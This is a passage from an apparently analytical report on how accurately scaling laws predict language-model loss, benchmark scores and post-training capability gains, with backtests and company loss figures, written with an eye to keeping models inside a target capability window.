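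OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate, and showed the match on a chart without giving a percentage error. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) later refitted the published curve, which covers about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A formula with a floor on the loss accounted for 99.99% of the variation in loss, compared with 96% for one without. Extrapolating so far was impressive, but this was a single success that OpenAI announced afterwards, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

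Marin, a team that develops language models in the open, has since built a series of models called Delphi using one recipe, with fixed rules for changing settings such as the learning rate as the models grow. Before training the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens, the team registered a prediction of its loss. According to the description of a smaller Delphi model, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the prediction was within 0.2% of the result and used 300 times less compute than the run.

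With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a 0.2% change in the loss of such a model corresponds to about 10% more or less compute. A developer would rarely care about a difference that small.

Small percentage errors can mislead, though, when loss falls slowly as compute grows. In *Predict before you train* (2026), Uslu, Nachman and Ré tested Hoffmann's formula on a particle physics model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. They fitted the formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute as any in the fit. The mean error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%. But nearly doubling the compute, from the third of these models to the fourth, lowered the loss by only about 0.5%, or about twice the mean error. This forecast is therefore much less useful for aiming than Marin's,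 despite the similar percentages.

Other tests have gone worse. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) trained language models with up to 2 billion parameters and found that Hoffmann's formula extrapolated well to about 20 times the fitted compute. Its predictions worsened quickly at 100 times and beyond, and the same pattern appeared in Hoffmann's original data. In their longest test, which extrapolated to about 1,000 times the fitted compute, the formula's average error on their scale was 9.0 for the large runs, compared with 0.8 for the runs used to fit it. Their own formula, which imitates the training process and accounts for batch size, had average errors of 2.5 on the large runs and 2.8 on the fitted ones.

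*Skaling* (2026) found a similar decline in accuracy. On one collection of training runs, Hoffmann's formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A formula's close match to the runs used to fit it is therefore poor evidence that it will work at a much larger scale.

Marin's forecast succeeded at 300 times the compute probably in part because it was for an easier case than the forecasts that failed. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* points out that predicting loss for every combination of size and data requires a more complete set of small runs than predicting the best loss at each compute budget. Marin also used fixed rules to adjust the training settings with scale, which should keep a large model from being trained worse, relative to its size, than a small one.

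The usual error bars are a poor guide to how much a developer should trust a particular forecast. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, intervals that should have contained the true losses 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time beyond the fitted range. A developer who used such intervals to estimate the spread of targeting errors would overestimate the chance of landing in a capability window.

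### What breaks a fit

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem. The law's constants describe one way of building a model, and they can change when the developer changes the data, the architecture or the training method.

A new data mixture changes the floor most directly, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the kind of test text mostly added a constant to the loss, which a few small runs could measure. The effect on the best model size is less clear. For Gopher's compute budget, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) put the best size at 70 billion parameters on the C4 web dataset, while Hoffmann's formula gave 40 billion on a different dataset. Some of that gap probably comes from the faulty fit, since one of Hoffmann's other methods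 gave over 60 billion on the original data. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar exponents on web text and code when the model saw each piece of text only once, so a developer who runs out of new text and repeats the old can't assume that the same curve applies.

New architectures need their own ladders of small training runs. Diffusion language models, for instance, gradually fill in or clean up a whole passage, whereas ordinary models write one token at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion models improve with scale at a similar rate to ordinary models, but make the best use of a given compute budget with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as Hoffmann's rule recommends and a correspondingly smaller model.

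Some problems appear only in the large run. Marin trained a model with 32 billion parameters using largely the same recipe that had worked at 8 billion. Between about 70,000 and 80,000 updates, the loss became unstable, and the team had to change the recipe partway through. Forecasts from scaling laws assume that the large run will train as smoothly as the small ones, but a smooth curve through the small runs doesn't show whether it will. If the developer changes the recipe during the run, the original forecast no longer describes the model being trained.

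Better algorithms also make old curves obsolete, by producing a lower loss than the curves predict. Chinchilla, for example, reached a lower loss than forecasts based on Kaplan's advice. A developer can fit a new curve after each improvement, but it will predict well only if the improvement also works at full scale. Porian and colleagues found that gradually lowering the learning rate helped both small and large models, while their corrections to the warm-up and optimizer settings mainly helped small ones. A developer needs to test an improvement at several model sizes to learn whether it helps large models too.

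Marin's next forecast, for a mixture-of-experts model, was also too high. Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16 billion out of 129 billion. Its final loss was lower than the 2.252 predicted in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). Under a plan with a capability window, an error in this direction is dangerous because the model could end up above the window.

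### From loss to ability

With a fixed recipe, a well-tuned ladder and a stable run, developers can sometimes predict loss to within a few tenths of a percent at 100 to 300 times the compute of the runs in the fit. That is probably accurate enough for loss to be a minor part of the targeting error, but a loss prediction doesn't establish what the finished model will be able to do. For example, the score on a multiple-choice question depends on how much probability the model gives to particular wrong answers as well as to the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* identifies this as a reason that test scores are harder to forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more hopeful about forecasting scores directly from compute.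 OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a set of coding problems, but warned in the same report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

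## Predicting test scores from smaller models

As with loss, developers usually forecast a model's test scores from a ladder of smaller models.

### Through loss, or straight from compute

The two-step method goes by way of loss. The developer fits one curve that relates compute to loss and another that relates loss to the test score, then feeds the first curve's forecast into the second. Meta used a version of this for its Llama 3 models, according to Krajewski and colleagues. Instead of the average loss on ordinary text, Meta used the loss on the correct answers to the test's own questions. The second curve is often an S-shaped one, such as

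score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the score from random guessing, a is how far the score can rise above that, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k is its steepness.

The direct method leaves loss out. Krajewski and colleagues relate the score Q to training compute C with

−ln Q = A/C^α

where A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. If guessing gets 25%, for example, a score of 70% becomes 60%.

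In the two-step method, the second curve can magnify an error from the first. Suppose guessing gets 0%, the top score is 100%, and k is 10. If the developer's forecast of the loss is 0.02 too high, the forecast score will be about 5 points too low in the middle of the curve, but only about 1 point too low near 95%. Suppose the second curve also has an error of 3 points. In the middle of the curve, the two errors typically combine to √(25 + 9), or 5.8 points, if they are independent. If they are in the same direction, they add up to 8 points.

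Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods on models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct formula had an average error of 2.0% of the true score, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. These averages seem to cover only five multiple-choice tests, because the direct formula's average error on those five is also 2.0% in the fuller results. The direct formula's average error on all twelve tests, which include maths and programming, was 4.7%.

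The direct method also has a weakness because compute doesn't reflect differences in the training data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design on different mixtures of the same sources. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, and on a set of reasoning tasks. A developer who changes the mixture therefore needs a new ladder. Loss does respond to the data, which is a reason to keep the two-step method, but Ge and colleagues also found that open models with the same loss could have different scores. To correct for this, they gave more weight to the tokens that matter most for a particular skill. With those weights, the forecasts had a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical miss of about 3 points.

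### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps that all have to be right, and a model's loss on each step halves whenever its training compute grows tenfold. The chance of getting a step right is *e* raised to minus the loss, and the chance of getting the whole task right is that number to the tenth power.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
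|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test with 200 such tasks, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about four right. A chart of the scores would be nearly flat at first and then rise steeply, although the models improved steadily at every step.

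The rise is predictable in principle. The negative logarithm of the score is ten times the loss per step, so it also halves with each tenfold increase in compute. This is Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula with α at about 0.3. In practice, the small models' scores are hard to measure. A model that scores 0.03% succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, so a developer who tries each task once or twice can't tell its score from zero.

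Researchers disagree about how many real jumps have this explanation. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* cites earlier work finding that apparent jumps can come from the scoring rule or from too few samples. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto support this view in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They pooled results from 77 open models in 21 families and found that a single factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across eight standard tests. Scores on several tasks known for sudden jumps followed a smooth S-curve, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent (a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task).

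This is good evidence that jumps in test scores can be predictable, but the method predicts a model's scores on hard tests from its scores on easier ones. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would have to forecast the easier scores too.

Du and colleagues (2024) argued that scores on some tasks become predictable only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites this and other work in which some jumps in scores remained "stubbornly emergent" under different scoring rules. If such a threshold exists, small models whose loss is above it show no trend for a developer to extend, however precisely the developer measures their scores.

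If a plan needs a model's capability to stay within a window, a jump in its score matters even if it comes only from multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps. A system that has to finish a ten-step research task is almost useless at a 1.8% success rate and quite useful at 37%. The same applies to a dangerous ten-step task. A smoother measure can help a developer anticipate the rise, but it doesn't widen the window.

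### How wrong answers disturb multiple-choice scores

Multiple-choice tests are also difficult to forecast because of how they are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traced this problem using five families of open models and twelve tests. Scoring starts with the probability that the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The scoring program then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

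Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong option 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model has learned what sort of answer fits the question, and gives the correct option 20% and the same wrong option 25%. The probability of the correct answer has risen tenfold, but the model now gets the question wrong. An even larger model, at 60% and 10%, gets it right again. A developer who forecast only the probability of the correct answer would miss both changes.

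On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the probabilities were rescaled over the listed options, this was true for only about 40% of questions, and accuracy was even more weakly correlated with compute. The Brier score, which measures the probabilities a model assigns instead of only whether its answer is right, didn't solve the problem because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The researchers suggest forecasting those probabilities as well.

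These correlations are for single questions. A test score averages over many questions, so much of the movement on individual questions cancels out. This helps explain how Krajewski and colleagues could forecast ARC Challenge scores to within 1.3%.

### GPT-4 and other early forecasts

The best-known forecast of a test score is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI recorded the forecast before training ended and based it on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the direct method, fitting a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate.

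OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the group in OpenAI's chart and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems made sense because the method needs a pass rate measurable in small models, but those problems were also the most likely to reveal something that only the large model could do.

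The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, where extending the trend from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse than they did. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision. It should judge by the odds, even when a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones because they tended to judge by the outcome, but GPT-4 did very well.

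David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) found that extrapolating by a factor of ten in compute gave an average error of about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For single tasks, the average error was about 18 points. Combined scores can be easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks can cancel underestimates on others. However, a safety plan may depend on a single task, in which case an accurate prediction of the combined score is of little use.

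### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. On 18 (39%), scores improved and fit a straight line after a simple transformation. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

Lourie and colleagues didn't hold back any large models to test predictions on, so 39% isn't a success rate for forecasts. Some of the curves they counted as irregular might still be predictable with another formula. The ten-step example, for instance, produces a flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

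The shape of the trend can also depend on how researchers run the test. Lourie and colleagues show that three of ten tasks shared by two studies had different trends in each. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A developer could fix that by testing models that cover a wider range, but might give up on the task too early.

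Some tests are harder to forecast partly because a model's score varies from one checkpoint to the next, even near the end of training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation and found that a 1-billion-parameter model's scores on ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. A forecast can't reliably be more precise than this variation allows, because the final score depends partly on when training stops.

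They then used the two-step method to forecast 30 test scores for a 13-billion-parameter model from models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. The error was 4.3% of the true score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 38.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Tests with more wobble tended to have larger errors, but wobble accounted for less than half of the variation in error between tests.

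Their results also show an exception to the advice to forecast averages. The forecast for the average over all 30 tests had an error of 2.3%, but the forecast for the average over six maths tests had an error of 46%, which was worse than for GSM8K alone. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't help if forecasts from the small models are wrong in the same direction on every test.

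As one remedy, Heineman and colleagues forecast the model's loss on the correct answers instead of its score. The forecast error on GSM8K fell from 38.6% to 5.9%, and forecasts improved for about three-quarters of the tests. But the developer still needs the second step, converting loss into a score, to predict how many problems the model will solve.

### How far ahead a forecast works

Forecasts generally get worse as the gap grows between the smaller models used to fit the curve and the target model. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of eight open models with downloadable checkpoints from throughout training. They predicted the largest model's score on 128 problems from GSM8K. That model has 12 billion parameters. They fitted the curve repeatedly, each time raising the compute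 limit for the models included.

The forecast became useful once the largest model in the ladder used at least about 1% of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at roughly 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, that means a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%. When every model in the ladder was below the 1% level, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

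Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The constants in that formula were far more stable, and barely changed even when the fit included only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. The forecasts were about as accurate as the others. They also relied on knowing the large model's probability for the worked solutions, which a developer would have to forecast separately before training.

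The two-step method starts from loss forecasts, which also become less reliable the further they extrapolate. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), they held up across one factor of ten but became unreliable beyond that, again because the small runs left the loss floor uncertain. A second curve from loss to score is unlikely to correct those errors.

A developer can avoid most of the extrapolation from smaller models by starting the large run and forecasting from its early results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to predict scores for the rest of a training run from the first 20%. The network learned from 144 earlier runs and doesn't use a fixed formula. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve that predicts score from loss.

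Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the true loss at every point, so its 3.56-point error came entirely from the second step of the two-step method and would remain even with a perfect forecast of loss. The network's 1.99-point error is not comparable with the errors of forecasts made before training, because the network used data on how this particular model was learning and had to forecast only as far as five times the compute already used.

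The network also gave a range with each forecast. The range was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. A well-calibrated range may be more useful than a slightly better central estimate to a developer deciding how far below the top of a target window to aim.

### Tests on which small models score zero

Small models often entirely lack the abilities that matter most for safety. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) therefore give the models help. They might put the first part of a worked solution into the prompt, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. A stronger "teacher" model can also influence each word the smaller model writes. They can adjust each kind of help gradually, starting from none.

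With enough help, even weak models solve some problems, and their scores then rise smoothly with both help and compute. The central part of the formula is

score = ℓ + (a − ℓ) / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, ℓ and a are the lower and upper limits, and the β constants set the slope and position of the curve. The full version adds a minimum score, so that the curve can stay flat for very weak models. The ratio of β₁ to β₂ says how much help is worth as much as a given increase in compute. After fitting the formula to small models at many levels of help, the researchers set H to zero and read off the forecast for a large model working alone.

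Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of models Marin built for forecasting. Without help, every Delphi model below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, all but the smallest scored above 7%. Using the teacher method on only the models of up to 10²⁰ operations, the researchers forecast the 10²³-operation model's score to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models with up to a tenth of the target's compute reduced the error only to 12 points.

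Extrapolating a test score this accurately over a factor of 1,000 took repeated training runs. The researchers trained most of the small models three times with different random starting points and averaged the scores. With a single run at each size, the average error over nine versions of the forecast rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

They also tried hints on released models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using problems from AIME (a hard high-school maths competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult expert questions). Across these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints, compared with 21 for an ordinary curve. The ordinary curve was sometimes a weak baseline, because it produced a forecast that a sensible developer would have rejected. Fitted to just two Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero, it predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored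 12%.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the main backtests. The study by Lourie and colleagues is a classification of curves and has no forecast error.

| Study | What it predicted | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Nothing held out; shapes of curves on 46 tasks | None | 39% of tasks predictable |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 tests, direct method | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Average error 4.7% of the score, or 2.0 points |
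| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pass rate on 128 maths problems | Useful up to about 100 times the compute | Error about 10% of the negative log pass rate |
| Heineman and colleagues | Scores on 30 tests, two-step method | About 13 times the parameters | Error 4.3% on MMLU, 38.6% on GSM8K, 2.3% on the 30-test average |
| Hu and colleagues | Rest of a run from its first 20%, 66 tasks | 5 times the compute already used | Average error 2.0 points; 3.6 for an S-curve given the true loss |
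| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model | 1,000 times the compute | Within 3 points; 13 for an ordinary curve |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Hard maths and expert questions, and GSM8K, five model families | Varies | Median error 4.3 points; 21 for an ordinary curve |

Some of the disagreement is only about units. Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts had a relative error of 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test, and 3.7% on HellaSwag. In percentage points, the LBPP forecast was more accurate, missing by 1.5 points compared with 3.0 for HellaSwag. Its relative error was larger because LBPP scores were low.

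The choice of tasks explains more of the difference between the studies' results. Krajewski and colleagues used popular tests and fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points better than guessing, which avoids the flat region where forecasts usually fail. Lourie and colleagues used every task from the earlier study, including the irregular ones. In their main results, van Adrichem and colleagues kept only combinations of test and model family in which some models scored zero and others didn't, the situation their method was designed for.

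The gap between the small models and the target model also affects accuracy, but studies with smaller gaps weren't always more accurate. The hint method predicted well over a factor of 1,000, while Heineman and colleagues missed badly on the same maths test over a smaller gap in model size. The quality of the information from the small models seems to matter at least as much as how small they are.

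Van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after looking at how scores varied across whole model families, including the large models they later held back. Krajewski and colleagues settled on their power law after noticing a nearly straight line in preliminary work. Both teams fitted the constants using only smaller models, so these were real tests, but seeing those earlier results made them somewhat easier than forecasting a model that nobody has seen. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 didn't have this advantage, but it is a single case, and OpenAI chose which problems to include.

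### What a few points of score mean for aiming

Epoch AI's formula for the ECI can convert an error in a score into an error in capability. On WeirdML, the set of machine-learning problems from Epoch AI's example, scores rise slowly with capability. An error of 4.3 points in the middle of its range corresponds to about 2 ECI points, and an error of 21 points to about 11. On ARC-AGI, where scores rise faster, the same errors correspond to about 1 and 4 ECI points.

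When a model scores near the bottom of a test's range, a small error in the predicted score can mean a large error in predicted capability. If a developer forecasts 5% on WeirdML and the model gets 9.3%, the difference is about 8 index points, or roughly three times the time horizon by Epoch AI's rough conversion. None of the backtests used WeirdML, so these figures only illustrate the scale. Still, they suggest using tests on which the target model should score near the middle of the range. An index that combines many tests would help further, as long as their errors aren't all in the same direction.

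### What small open models cannot show

Most of these backtests used models far smaller than those that safety plans are meant for. Training the largest Delphi model took 10²³ operations, about a sixth of what Chinchilla took in 2022. The 13-billion-parameter model that Heineman and colleagues forecast took about two-thirds as many as Chinchilla. A method that works across a 1,000-fold increase in compute at this scale might also work across the next 1,000-fold increase, but the backtests can't establish that, especially if new abilities appear only once loss falls below some level.

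The tests are also much easier than the work in question. In May 2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* noted that researchers had not tried earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Van Adrichem and colleagues have since partly filled this gap, but with questions that a model answers in one go. A research project requires a long series of decisions, and no backtest here covers anything like it. Hints could in principle help, for example by starting a model partway through a successful attempt, but an unsolved alignment problem has no known solution to take hints from.

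A leading developer might achieve smaller errors than these studies report. It has a purpose-built ladder with a consistent recipe, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues had only one such ladder among their five families. It can also afford to repeat its small runs, which made a large difference to the hint method.

But the ladders consist mainly of pretrained models, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change the scores. The Qwen and Gemma models did have post-training, but a single developer trained all the sizes in each family in broadly the same way. Forecasting the scores of the largest model in such a family doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the post-training as well as the size, as companies usually do from one model to the next.

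## How far capability moves after pretraining

A forecast for a pretrained model does not include the capability that post-training adds. For a long time, outsiders could only guess how much this was, because the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other, so outsiders can now compare a model's loss with the finished system's capability.

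### Two loss curves on two scales

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, reaching 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with a model that OpenAI had in November but had not released.

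Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They start at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023. Three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Fable 5 reached 0.250 in June 2026, Fable 5.2 later reached 0.237, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

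Kaplan warns that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, as Faisal reports. Each company measured loss on its own codebase, some code is much easier to predict than other code, and the tokenizers differ. Claude 1's loss corresponds to a perplexity of 1.37, which is much better than the 2.08 of OpenAI's November model three and a half years later, even though Claude 1 was far less capable.

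Percentages don't make the companies' losses comparable, because nobody knows how much of each loss is irreducible. Anthropic's loss fell by 28% from Claude 1 to the November model. If the irreducible floor on Anthropic's code is 0.05, the company has removed a third of the removable loss. If the floor is 0.15, it has removed more than half. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki raises four problems with the measure, including the unknown floor. They think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for comparing companies. That would put the curves on one scale but leave the floor unknown.

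### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan also gave the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. The table lists some of them, again from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Company's code used for the test | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | OpenAI | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | OpenAI | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | OpenAI | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | OpenAI | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | Anthropic | 130 |
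| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | Anthropic | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | Anthropic | 140.5 |

On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's models gained 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 with almost no change in loss, and 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. If Epoch AI's rough conversion holds for this version, a 22-point gain corresponds to a time horizon about 20 times as long. Anthropic's models gained 10.5 points at constant loss in the eight months between the first and last Sonnet models in the table.

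GPT-4.5 is a difficult case for developers who want to aim at a capability level using loss alone. It predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If a developer had tried to limit capability by refusing to train any model with a loss under 0.89, this rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, post-training as letting it access that knowledge, and the scaffold as letting it apply that knowledge. On this view, GPT-4.5 knew more than o3 but could do less with what it knew. The loss test also doesn't measure the benefit of thinking a problem through. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, doesn't lower the model's perplexity.

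Loss still matters when post-training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. According to Raschka, loss continues to be a good guide to the performance people notice in practice. Loss is also a better guide than the amount of training compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for so much of the progress that a run's total compute is a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than its loss.

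The gaps in the table show how much a developer still has to forecast once it knows the loss. They aren't targeting errors, since OpenAI meant o1 to be better than GPT-4o and may have known roughly how much better it would be. To keep the error from post-training below 2 points, OpenAI would have had to predict the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to within about 9%. Neither company has published a forecast of that kind, so we can't check how accurately they can predict these gains.

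### What one per cent of loss is worth

The best loss forecasts made before training are accurate to a few tenths of a per cent. Kaplan's figures allow a rough conversion of an error of that size into index points.

From Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's November model, the loss fell from 0.237 to 0.225 and the index rose from 179.4 to 186.3. That is a gain of 6.9 points for a 0.012 drop in loss, or 575 points per unit of loss. At this rate, a developer whose loss forecast was 1% too high, or about 0.0024, would end up with a model about 1.4 points stronger than intended.

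The calculation is only an illustration. It attributes the whole gain to the lower loss, although Anthropic presumably improved its post-training in the same period. Other pairs of models also give very different results.

| Comparison | Fall in loss | Change in index | Points per 1% of the first model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | +4.7 | 5.9 |
| Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 | 0.005 | +2.8 | 1.4 |
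| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | 0.006 | +2.0 | 0.8 |
| Opus 5.5 to Anthropic's August internal model | 0.005 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's November internal model | 0.012 | +6.9 | 1.4 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.141 | +27.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.143 | +49.4 | 3.1 |

The largest figure, 5.9, is based on a fall in loss so small that rounding could change it by half. The negative figure is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's August model predicted code better than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower, perhaps because it had less post-training. The last two rows end at the same model and start from almost the same loss, but their figures differ by a factor of nearly two because o3 had already had reasoning training and GPT-4o had not.

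These charts therefore don't give a developer a dependable rate for converting changes in loss into index points. But even at 5.9 points per 1%, a forecast error of 0.2%, like Marin's for its largest Delphi model, would move the index by only 1.2 points. At the more typical rates, the same error would move the index by less than 1 point. At any of these rates, errors in forecasting loss would have to be much larger to matter as much as the gaps between models with equal loss.

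### The drift at constant loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses models from many developers to estimate how much ability usually changes at a given loss, which a few pairs of models from two companies can't show. The study, from the AI safety research group Aether, covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov could obtain both the finished model's ECI score and the pretrained model it was built from.

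Open models also avoid the problem of incomparable scales. Ivanov ran all the pretrained models on the same text, which people had written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses so that the tokenizer made no difference. The next step was to fit a straight-line formula,

index = a − b × loss + c × date

where the date is the finished model's release date in years, and a, b and c are constants. The constant *c* is the interesting one, because it says how fast the index rises over time among models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. (The match with the 6.9 points between the two Anthropic models is a coincidence.)

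The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Epoch AI's trend for the frontier as a whole is faster, at 16.6 points a year.

On these numbers, a developer who used a year-old formula to convert loss into capability would overshoot the target by 6.9 points on average. If the developer aimed for the middle of a 10-point capability window, an error of that size would put the model above the top of the window. The developer can add the average drift to the forecast, but this only helps if post-training improves about as much next year as it did last year.

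Improvement may not be so regular. OpenAI gained 22 points at constant loss in about a year, between GPT-4o and o3, and the Sonnet models gained around 16 points a year. Both rates are much higher than 6.9 points a year. Both gains span the period when reasoning training arrived, whereas every model in Ivanov's sample already had it. The regression therefore measures the steady improvement after that jump but leaves out the jump. If another equally important training method appears, the first developer to use it will see an error far outside Ivanov's interval.

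The formula also accounts for 90% of the variance in the 19 scores, but its typical error is still about a third of the scores' standard deviation, because standard deviation is the square root of variance. If the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the errors would have one of about 3. These errors are for models used to fit the formula, and its prediction for a new model would probably be somewhat less accurate.

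The date is a proxy for every improvement over those 18 months that didn't show up in the loss. Most of this is probably post-training, but some could be distillation from stronger models or training aimed at the benchmarks. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to the leading closed models. The small sample adds to the uncertainty, as does the absence of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for Aether's machine. Restricting the sample, for instance to a single company's models, sometimes changed the estimate considerably, but 52% always stayed within the error bars.

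### Loss sped up, and the index did not

If loss determined capability, a sudden change in the trend of one should appear in the other. OpenAI's figures give a chance to look.

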